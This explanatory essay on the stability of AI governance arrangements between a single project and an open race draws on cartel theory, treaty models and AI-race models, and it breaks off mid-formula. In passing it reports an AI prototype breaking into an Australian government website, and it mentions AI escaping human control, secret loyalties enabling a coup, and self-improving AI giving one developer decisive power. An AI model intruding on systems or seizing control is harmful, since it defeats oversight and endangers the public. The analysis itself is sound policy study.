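# Whether Arrangements Between One AI Project and an Open Race Can Last

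## What lies between one AI project and an open race

Frontier AI development is the training of AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies, known as frontier labs, do most of it; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Debate over how companies and governments should organise this work tends to start from two extremes. Under a monopoly, one company, state or project controls frontier development and no rival can catch up. In an open race, several developers each advance as fast as they can, with no effective common limit. Many proposals are middle arrangements, which fall between the two.

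Middle arrangements appeal because both extremes look dangerous. A monopoly puts great power in few hands, and a race rewards developers for neglecting safety. But a plan that relies on a middle arrangement fails if the arrangement turns into a monopoly or an open race before the danger has passed. Suppose a government counts on a pact among four labs to hold development back for the three years that safety researchers say they need. If one lab breaks the pact in the second year, the race begins anyway, and the three labs that kept their word start behind.

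### The range of arrangements

Five types of arrangement cover most of the range between one AI project and an open race. They differ in who sets the pace, who may start a new frontier project, and who can punish a developer that breaks the rules.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who may enter | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated oligopoly (a few rival companies) | Each company for itself | Anyone with the money, chips and staff | Nobody, since there is no common limit to break |
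| Voluntary pacing pact | The signatories together | Anyone; outsiders owe the pact nothing | Only the other signatories, for instance by speeding up again |
| Industry standards body | A board that the member companies set up | Anyone may build; the body decides whom its standards cover | The body, with whatever powers its members grant it |
| Licensed group of developers | A public regulator | Only developers that the regulator approves | The state, through fines or loss of the licence |
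| Jointly owned project | The owners, by agreed voting rules | New owners whom the existing ones admit | The owners, under the terms of their own agreement |

The American market comes close to an unregulated oligopoly. In *United States*, a survey of the country's new AI rules, Tam reports that the federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and that bills for mandatory audits and shutdown mechanisms have yet to become law. Some states have gone further. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. But these requirements do not limit how fast a lab may develop AI or how many labs there may be. Such an oligopoly lies between one project and an open race only to the extent that its few members hold back for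 their own reasons.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it is working with Google and Anthropic to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be based on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs first wanted federal oversight, and that nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers the body would have. Membership is also unsettled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, reports that the first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models,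 whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The standards could still apply to them later if their models become capable enough.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. So far, a pacing pact would have mostly statements to build on. For example, 李 mentions an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the UN Security Council that his company would slow down, though such a promise binds only the company that makes it.

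The nearest case to a licensed group is in Australia, where the government announced on 10 November 2026 mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". The plan sets conditions for doing business in one country and does not license the training of models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the government has not named a starting date or the thresholds that determine which companies the plan covers. Punishment also depends on the regulator hearing about an incident, which can take months. An OpenAI prototype broke into an Australian government website in June, and the company told the government in September, through a generic inbox that staff check once a day, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI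 safeguards* (2026) recounts.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a purer form of licensing in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Several projects would continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, model joint ownership on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up and owned a global satellite system. A joint project with no rivals would be a monopoly over development, but unlike an ordinary monopoly, it would have several owners who had to agree on what to do with it.

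### Three meanings of stability

"Stable" can mean that no party gains by leaving. Such an arrangement is a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps out of self-interest, without an outside authority. "Stable" can also mean that the arrangement survives shocks, such as a technical breakthrough, a change of government or a serious accident. Or it can mean only that the arrangement lasts long enough for its purpose.

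Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Two equally matched labs may have strong reasons to keep a pact with each other but lose them when a third lab appears in another country. A standards body might keep all its members through every crisis because it requires nothing of them, which would make it durable but useless. Some arrangements do not need to be permanent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends that a coalition of democratic countries run the first project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) under an explicitly interim agreement with a time limit, and settle the definitive agreement later.

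According to Davidson and Hadshar, the crucial time for a slowdown is between human-level and superintelligent AI. Nobody knows how long that period will be, so nobody knows how long a pact would need to last. A fairly fragile pact might be enough for one year, but even a sturdy one might not last twenty.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The first kind of stability has an exact definition in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In this example, two labs, A and B, must each either pace or race. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second. Higher payoffs are better, and for now only their ranking matters.

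| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own choice alone, but joint pacing is not. The open race is therefore stable in the first sense of the word.

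The effect of a penalty for racing depends on which labs it applies to. Suppose a lab that races while the other paces incurs a penalty of 2. Racing alone now yields 2 instead of 4, so joint pacing becomes a Nash equilibrium. But joint racing remains one too, and two labs that distrust each other can still end up there. Suppose instead that the penalty applies to every lab that races, whatever the other does. Joint racing now yields 0 each, and a lab would do better to pace and get 1, so joint pacing is the only equilibrium. The second penalty works as a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once, and someone must be able to impose it on both labs together.

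When AI labs abandon mutual restraint, the result can be a monopoly rather than a race. In *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagines several equally advanced labs that all decline to sell their best models. Setting up a sales operation costs $10 million. A lone seller makes $100 million, while two or more sellers drive the price down until each loses its $10 million. The participant suggests that the labs might all hold back and punish any that sold. Yet on these numbers a lab that sells while the others abstain clears about $90 million, so abstaining together is not an equilibrium. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the other labs would lose money by following the first seller, so the market settles on one. The participant came to think the no-sales case too unlikely to deserve much attention,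 since companies rarely all refuse to offer something that would be profitable for one of them.

In both games the labs choose once, but real labs choose repeatedly and can react to each other, which makes restraint easier to sustain under some conditions.

### What pushes an arrangement out of the middle

Defection, which means breaking an agreement openly or secretly to gain on those who keep it, pushes towards an open race. New entry usually does the same. A lab that never signed a pact can overtake those that did, which must then choose between keeping the pact and trying to regain their position. High revenue attracts entrants. Davidson and Hadshar observe that if AGI earns more than double what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still cover their costs.

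Mergers push towards monopoly. Another forum discussion, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, suggests that the dozen or so major AI companies may have to merge. One commenter replies that they could instead pause scaling, or earn enough to each finance the largest systems alone.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it governs, also tends towards monopoly, because established firms gain from requirements that newcomers cannot meet. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear that the planned standards body will create such a barrier. Capture can also do harm without changing the number of firms, if the limits on insiders stop constraining them in practice.

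The last pressure is a widening capability gap between the leading developer and its rivals. It pushes towards monopoly once the rivals cannot catch up, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, could bring that point on quickly. Before then, its effect is less clear. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a country with a large lead has less reason to race because it has room to slow down. A moderate gap might therefore make the leader less inclined to race while tempting everyone behind it to defect.

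### One western project or several

How much effort a middle arrangement deserves depends partly on how bad a single project would be. Davidson and Hadshar, who call their essay a rough research note, compare one western AGI project with several. They use "centralising" to mean merging all the existing projects or closing all but the leader, and they mostly use "western" to mean American.

One project would remove the competition between western companies. The gain would probably not be large, since regulation could also reduce that competition, and rivals sometimes compete on safety by scrutinising each other's systems and publishing safety research. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling all western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause. It might also bring bureaucracy, prompt China to centralise in turn, and make a pause politically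 harder, because the public case for the project would have been to beat China.

Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the project would be closer to the US government. A small group could also more easily build secret loyalties into AI systems, which raises the risk of a coup. Designers could build checks and balances into a single project, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. This argument is as much about stability as about power, because rivals constrain a lab whether or not it wants them to.

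One project might have better information security, meaning protection of its trained models from theft, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. Davidson and Hadshar reply that it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. A critic in the LessWrong thread uses invented numbers to argue that one project would still be safer. If a thief has a 50% chance of success against one project, the chance might fall to 33% against each of three, because the thief's effort is divided. But the thief needs only one success, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The comparison depends on the three attempts being independent and on a theft from any of the three projects being as bad as a theft from the single project.

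They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They have not modelled how this trades off against the risk that AI itself escapes human control. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from what people intend, below 10%, which is lower than many in the field put it. A reader who thinks the risk is much higher could accept most of their analysis and still want one project. The main objection in the thread is similar: each additional project is another chance to build a misaligned system, and one such system may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Defenders of several projects answer that one responsible lab could also find and share a solution that helps all the others. One of these defenders later reported being more worried about racing than before, and thought two projects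 were probably better than either one or six.

None of this would matter if centralisation were inevitable, and Davidson and Hadshar consider three reasons to think it is. They reply that rising training costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily one, and that governments can get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging projects. The hardest case is a leader whose self-improving AI gives it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. For this case they propose outside oversight, cheap public access to models near the frontier, and requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. These remedies might work, but each needs someone who can make the world's strongest developer comply even as its lead grows, so the case against inevitability depends on rules that may not last.

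Participants in the thread disagree about what counts as centralisation. One expects the US government to take control of AGI projects without merging them, partly because a merger would slow them down. The critic who brought up the urn argues that regulation strict enough to work, with a central process deciding who may train which models, is already centralisation. A defender of the essay answers that the word should apply only when a single project does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. This narrower definition distinguishes two systems that would fail in different ways. A weakened licensing authority would leave several organisations able to train frontier models and start racing again, whereas a merged project that escaped its checks would have no western rival to contain it.

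## Cartel theory: when rivals keep an agreement to hold back

Economists have long studied what changes when the rivals in a prisoner's dilemma meet repeatedly. Their main example is the cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices up or output down. A cartel member faces much the same temptation to cheat as a lab in a pacing pact. Many countries ban cartels, so a member usually cannot take a cheating partner to court, and the agreement has to be self-enforcing.

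### The gain from cheating and the cost of punishment

Suppose N equal firms sell the same product. If they all charge the monopoly price, they earn a total profit of 1 in each period, and each firm gets 1/N. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns the whole 1. In the next period the others notice and cut their prices to cost permanently, so no firm earns a profit again. A firm that is thinking of cheating therefore has to compare a profit of 1 in a single period with a profit of 1/N in every period.

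The answer depends on how much the firm cares about the future. The discount factor d is the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives one period from now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient firm has a d close to 1. A firm that keeps the agreement gets 1/N now, a payment worth d/N next period, one worth d²/N in the period after that, and so on. The series adds up to 1/(N(1 − d)). Cheating gives 1 now and nothing later. So the firm keeps the agreement if

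1/(N(1 − d)) ≥ 1, which rearranges to d ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain the agreement, three need 0.67 and five need 0.80. Extra members make the agreement harder to sustain because each loyal firm's share shrinks while the cheater's gain stays at 1.

This dependence on numbers holds in the price-cutting game but not in every repeated game. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives the general condition. The discount factor must be at least the cheater's one-period gain over a loyal member, divided by the difference between the cheater's payoff and the payoff under punishment. For the two labs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, this is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. In Barrett's own example, where countries cut a shared pollutant, the threshold is also 0.5, whether there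 are two countries or two hundred. The threshold depends on how much a single cheater can gain, and in the price-cutting game a cheater can take the whole market.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee restraint, because even patient firms may charge low prices from the start if they distrust each other.

### Slow detection and an uncertain end

So far the cheater has profited for one period. Now add a detection lag, the time between a defection and the moment others notice it and can respond. If the cheater collects the whole profit for k periods, cheating is worth 1 + d + d² and so on up to d^(k−1), which equals (1 − d^k)/(1 − d). The condition becomes

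d^k ≥ 1 − 1/N.

For three firms and a lag of four periods, d^4 must be at least 0.67, so d must be at least about 0.90. If each period is three months, the lag is a year, and the firms must value a payoff one year away at two-thirds or more of the same payoff today. Faster monitoring can allow much less patient firms to keep the agreement. With a lag of only three months, they could value a payoff one year away at as little as a fifth of the same payoff today.

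The market might also disappear, for example because a new technology replaces the product. Suppose the game ends with probability h after each period, whatever the firms do. Later profits arrive only if the game continues, so d(1 − h) replaces d in the condition. If d is 0.95 and h is 0.1, the effective discount factor is 0.855. Three firms can then keep an agreement with a lag of two periods (0.855² is 0.73) but not with a lag of three (0.855³ is 0.63).

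A known end date does more damage. In the last period no one can threaten future punishment, so every firm cheats. Because the firms foresee this, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A pacing pact with a fixed expiry date has this weakness unless the labs expect to need each other's cooperation afterwards.

### A prize that ends the contest

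In these examples the end of the game strikes loyal firms and cheaters alike. The calculation changes if cheating can itself end the contest. Suppose that a cheater has a probability s of winning outright, after which it earns the full 1 in every period and its rivals can do nothing about it. If it fails to win, it earns 1 once and the others punish it as before. Cheating is now worth s/(1 − d) + (1 − s), and a firm keeps the agreement only if

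d(1 − s) ≥ 1 − 1/N.

When s is 1, the left side is zero and no discount factor is high enough, because no rival will be able to punish the cheater. Even when victory is uncertain, patience helps only up to a point, because a patient firm gives more weight to a permanent prize as well as to future punishment. With d at its limit of 1, the condition reduces to s ≤ 1/N, so an agreement among three equal firms fails once a cheater has more than a one-in-three chance of a permanent win.

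### Secret cheating and innocent price wars

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated collusion as a problem of information. Cheating is profitable only until the other members detect the price cut and match it. Price cuts are harder to hide when they go to many customers. If a rival has a 1% chance of discovering each cut, the chance of discovering at least one is 63% with 100 customers and nearly 100% with 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartels to keep to their agreed prices for small buyers while members secretly gave discounts to a few large ones.

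Firms that cannot see a rival's prices have to infer cheating from the customers they lose. Because customers also leave for ordinary reasons, a firm needs many observations to tell cheating from chance. Carlton and Peltzman's *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the firm to a player who wonders whether a die is fair. If a fair die would make the player lose 30% of rounds, losing 20 out of 50 might be bad luck, since it is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Losing 400 out of 1,000 is very unlikely to be bad luck, since it is almost 7 standard deviations above.

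Stigler calculated how much business a cheater could win before its gains looked too large to be luck. In one case, ten sellers share 100 buyers, and 90% of buyers normally return to the same seller. A cheater can take customers worth about 5% of its sales from each rival, or roughly 50% from all nine, without giving any one of them good grounds for suspicion. If the nine rivals pool their records, the figure drops to about 29%, but one of the firms supplying those records may be cheating too.

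Stigler thought the best remedy was to fix each firm's share of the market and inspect its output, because a firm that cannot expand has no reason to cut prices. A cartel with weak enforcement can also set prices only slightly above the competitive level, so that its members have less to gain by cheating. Stigler admitted that his evidence for the theory was modest. Across 17 American industries, profits had no clear relation to concentration until the four largest firms made about 80% of the output. This pattern is consistent with his theory, but also with any other in which competition grows with the number of firms.

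In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied a cartel that faces uncertain demand. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce. A low price might mean that a rival has secretly produced too much, or only that customers are buying less. The firms therefore adopt a rule that if the price falls below a set trigger, they all spend a fixed number of periods producing what they would without an agreement, then resume cooperating.

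Under a well-chosen rule nobody cheats, since cheating makes a price war more likely. Price wars still happen, because demand sometimes falls on its own. Suppose that this happens in one cooperative period out of ten and that each price war lasts five periods. The cartel will then spend a third of its time in price wars, even though no member has cheated. Even if the firms are sure that a fall in demand is to blame, they still have to fight, because a member that expected forgiveness after every low price would start to cheat. The firms would lose less profit in shorter wars, but the threat of a shorter war is also a weaker deterrent to cheating.

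The two theories differ in what firms can observe. As Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out, Stigler's firms can see how much each rival sells but not its prices, while Green and Porter's can see the market price but not how much each rival produces. Neither theory explains everything cartels do. Bernheim and Madsen (2014), in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*, note that members of actual cartels cheat, apparently on purpose, and that the others often leave the cheating they detect unpunished. Standard models, in which the threat of punishment keeps members in line, explain neither fact. A real agreement may survive some cheating that would end it under the simple theory.

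### Why partial agreements tend to stay small

An agreement need not include everyone, and a firm may prefer to stay outside. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models a market of identical firms in which some form a cartel and set the price, while the rest take that price as given and produce as much as they like. The cartel members raise the price by cutting their own output. Outsiders get the same high price without cutting theirs, so they always earn more than members. Stigler had noticed this about mergers in 1950, writing that a merger's promoter gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

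A cartel can still last, because a firm that leaves lowers the price. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, once the price has adjusted. It is externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that with a finite number of identical firms, at least one cartel size meets both conditions. If the firms are so numerous and small that one departure doesn't affect the price, no cartel meets both.

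The stable cartel may be very small. In one worked example, the only stable size is three, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. With ten firms, a cartel of three raises each member's profit by 2.3% over the competitive level and each outsider's by 4.7%. No member leaves, because an outsider to a cartel of two would gain only 2.0%, and no outsider joins, because a member of a cartel of four would gain only 4.2%. If all ten firms joined, each would gain 33%, but any one of them would then do better by leaving.

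Scott Barrett applied the same idea to environmental treaties, which no court can force a country to obey. His FAO report considers ten identical countries that all benefit when any of them cuts pollution. Countries that sign choose the cuts that are best for the signatories as a group, while each of the others chooses what is best for itself.

| Countries that sign | Net benefit to each signatory | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
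|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

With two signatories, a third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 6,200 as an outsider but only 5,600 as a signatory, so the treaty stops at three. The treaty achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. The only punishment for leaving is that the remaining signatories cut pollution a little less. This punishment is credible because it is in their interest, but too weak to hold a large group together.

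The number of signatories depends on the cost and benefit functions, and others in Barrett's report give stable treaties of any size from no countries to all of them. But when many countries are involved, large treaties survive only where cooperation adds little to what countries would have done anyway. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved a version in which the signatories move first. With more than four countries, there is exactly one stable treaty. It has two, three or four signatories, and their welfare is close to the lowest that a treaty of any size would give them. The number three in these examples is therefore not a forecast for the three labs that are planning a standards body.

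Repeated play allows harsher punishments, but Barrett doubts that countries would carry them out. If one country cheated and the rest threatened never to cooperate again, all of them, including the punishers, would soon want to renegotiate, and a cheater can foresee this. Barrett therefore allows only punishments that the other countries would still want to impose after someone cheated, which limits the size of an agreement even among almost perfectly patient countries. In his simulation of rich countries paying poorer ones to conserve wildlife, at most three countries could sustain full cooperation when the total gain from it was 182 units, while 23 could when the gain was 0.2. Barrett had already used both approaches in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), with one model where countries choose whether to sign and another with repeated play. Such treaties could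 not improve much on what countries do alone in either model.

### Why rivals do not simply merge

A merger removes the problem of cheating between the merging firms, and some forum participants think AI companies will have to merge within a few years. But *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) found that a merger can reduce the merging firms' joint profits. It used the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price.

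Suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and every firm has the same constant cost per unit. With n firms, each earns a profit proportional to 1/(n + 1)², so three firms earn 1/16 each. If two of them merge, the two remaining firms earn 1/9 each. The merging pair's combined profit therefore falls from 0.125 to 0.111. The merged company cuts its output to raise the price, and the outsider expands in response. The outsider's profit rises by 78%, although it took no part in the merger.

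Under these assumptions, a merger is profitable only if it includes at least 80% of the firms. If four of five firms merge, they break even, because their combined profit before the merger (4/36) equals the merged firm's profit (1/9). In an industry of ten, a merger of eight reduces the merging firms' combined profit, and at least nine must merge to gain. Firms that merge two at a time would therefore have to accept lower profits for much of the way to monopoly.

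But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Deneckere and Davidson (1985), in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, found that when firms sell differentiated products and compete by setting prices, mergers of any size are profitable, and larger ones are more profitable. When the merged firm raises its prices, the outsiders raise theirs too, which helps the merged firm, whereas outsiders in the Cournot model respond by producing more. But the outsiders gain more than the merging firms, so each firm would still rather let others merge.

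Another objection is that two merged firms in the Cournot example are no stronger than one of their rivals. Their unit cost stays the same, and they make one production decision instead of two. Real mergers can cut costs or combine research that is worth more together, and in some models that include these effects, the merging firms gain while the outsiders lose. The simple model also cannot explain why mergers between two companies happen in nearly every industry.

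AI companies are closer to the conditions these objections describe. They sell differentiated products and set prices, and two labs that merged could pool chips, researchers and unpublished methods. The merger paradox is therefore weak evidence that AI labs will stay separate. It does show that rivals won't necessarily merge just because a monopoly would earn more in total, since the gain may go to firms outside the merger.

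### Which assumptions fit AI development

The threshold of 1 − 1/N assumes equal firms, but AI labs differ in revenue, computing power and technical lead. A firm that receives a share x of the joint profit keeps the agreement when d ≥ 1 − x. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the thresholds are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, so the agreement depends on the patience of the smallest firm. The others could give it a larger share, for instance through payments or access to their models. But the formula assumes that any cheater can take the whole market, and a lab that is two years behind probably cannot. It has little to lose if a pact breaks down, but also little chance of winning the race that follows. The lab most tempted to cheat may be one that is just close enough to overtake the leader.

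Hidden progress fits Stigler's theory less well than secret discounts do, and the difference makes a pacing pact harder to police. A secret price cut is useless unless it attracts customers, and rivals can detect it by watching customers move. A lab can train a stronger model and use it for its own research for months before any customer sees it. Frontier training runs are also much rarer than ordinary sales, so rivals have few observations to judge from, at best the 50 rounds of the dice game rather than the 1,000. Stigler thought collusion less feasible where the parties cannot identify a single best policy to agree on, and gave "directions of research" as an example. A limit on the computing power used for training would at least resemble an output quota that inspectors can check, but a lab that found better algorithms could still advance a long way within it.

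The Green and Porter problem would remain even under good inspection. A rival that suddenly releases a much better model may have broken the pact or may have had a good idea. Excusing every such release would invite cheating, but speeding up after each one would let honest discoveries set off a race. A pact could set out in advance how far and for how long its members may speed up, and how they return to restraint afterwards. That return is doubtful because a burst of AI development leaves behind more capable models and the knowledge of how to build them, whereas a price war leaves a market much as it was.

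The most important assumption is that the game continues. If rivals can copy or overtake any leader within a year, a defector has to face their response, and fairly patient labs could keep a pact. If recursive self-improvement can turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, the condition with s applies. For three equal labs with a discount factor of 0.95, the pact fails once a defector's chance of a permanent win exceeds about 30%. A long detection lag makes this worse, because it gives a defector more time to try to win before anyone responds. Nobody knows the true value of s, and the labs act on what they believe it to be, so a lab that wrongly expects a permanent win will still defect. But a lab that fears a rushed win would be catastrophic for itself too has a reason for restraint that ordinary cartel members lack.

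## Models of AI races with a shared risk of catastrophe

The members of a cartel can start again after a price war, but an AI race could end in a disaster that leaves no developer in business. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) was an early formal model of this danger. In the model, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the pressure to finish first leads developers to take greater risks.

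A developer that would lose all its profits in a disaster has a selfish reason to slow down. That reason is stronger the more the developer can lower the risk by itself. If two equally advanced labs are racing and one stops, the other carries on, and the lab that stopped faces much the same danger while earning less. So both labs may want a joint slowdown even though neither wants to slow down alone.

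### When two firms can pace each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard λ, the rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already. A hazard of 0.02 a year means roughly a 2% chance of disaster each year. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

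Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival races. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both race than when neither does.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may go some distance above the threshold and then pause until safety or its rival catches up. Two firms that are level with each other on the threshold rise with it at speed g. If they are a little above it, both pause. If they are far above it, both race, because waiting for safety would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to danger in the meantime. A pact may therefore never start if it comes too late.

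Suppose time is measured in years, the discount rate r is 0.15, α − β is 0.10, g is 0.5, and the hazard λ is the same at every distance above the threshold. If two level firms pace from the threshold forever, their profits grow by 5% a year, which is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 years of initial profit to each firm. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year until a disaster occurs, which is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ). Joint racing is therefore worth 14.3 years of initial profit to each firm at a hazard of 0.02 and 6.7 at 0.10.

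These figures compare the firms' payoffs when both do the same thing, and do not show which outcomes are equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives the cutoffs for firms that respond only to current capabilities and the current state of safety. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs are as follows.

| Hazard λ | Racing strategy | Pacing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | No equilibrium keeps level firms on the threshold forever |
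| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff in the example is 0.05, so the firms race at a hazard of 0.02. The upper cutoff depends on α itself, not only on α − β. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the upper cutoff is 0.15, and the firms can either pace or race at a hazard of 0.10. If α is 0.12 and β is 0.02, α − β is still 0.10, but the upper cutoff is 0.06, so a hazard of 0.10 rules out the racing strategy.

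To see why, take α = 0.30, β = 0.20 and a hazard of 0.10. If two level firms on the threshold both slow from full speed to half speed for a year, each loses about 15% of its later profits by slowing down but regains about 10% because its rival slows too. Each avoids a 10% risk of disaster for a net loss of about 5%. A leader that slows down for a year while its rival keeps racing loses the full 15% to avoid the same risk, so it will slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader facing a rival that always races loses only about 1.5% of its expected profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, but that loss is enough to make it prefer racing.

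A threat to race forever after any breach, like the punishment in cartel theory, can also sustain permanent pacing in the middle region. But patience matters less than in a cartel. With a constant hazard, r does not appear in either cutoff. If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, patient firms have more reason to pace, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. Faster progress in safety research also favours pacing, but when the hazard is proportional to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

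These results assume that both firms know the hazard and the position of the safety threshold. Real labs know neither, and two labs that disagree about the danger may each believe that a different row of the table applies.

### Hidden models and slow news

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models to themselves for a fixed time L before deploying them. Rivals see nothing until deployment, so a firm that secretly races can build up a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone responds. Pacing is impossible at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and possible at every lag if it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if L is short enough, and secrecy does the most damage when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20 in the example above, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last as about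 one year at a hazard of 0.06 and nearly six years at a hazard of 0.10.

They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a lab, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag. In their model, a system earns nothing and poses no danger until it is deployed. A real lab could use an undeployed system to speed up research and gain a longer lead, but it would also face the danger sooner.

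The earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. In this model, the danger comes from developing new technology, and existing systems are safe once both firms have stopped. If each firm learns immediately when its rival stops, both stop in time to limit the danger. A firm is willing to stop first because it knows that its rival will see this and follow. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there can be an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain.

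Trust matters too, because each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would each prefer to stop from the outset if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At an intermediate level, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. At the intermediate level, somewhat faster monitoring can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Much faster monitoring restores that equilibrium.

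### Three labs competing for a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much faster labs would move if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a fixed share of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning it.

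| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

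The figures in the row for three racing labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research. He then set the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would do this. The other rows follow from these choices and from further assumptions about safety research and computing power, so a reader who rejects the scenario has no reason to accept the 69 months.

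The model's main use is to separate two reasons for racing. A lab will arrive a month later only if the delay lowers the total hazard by enough to make up for what it loses. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, and the required reduction is just the monthly discount rate r, 0.0025. For each of N racing labs, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

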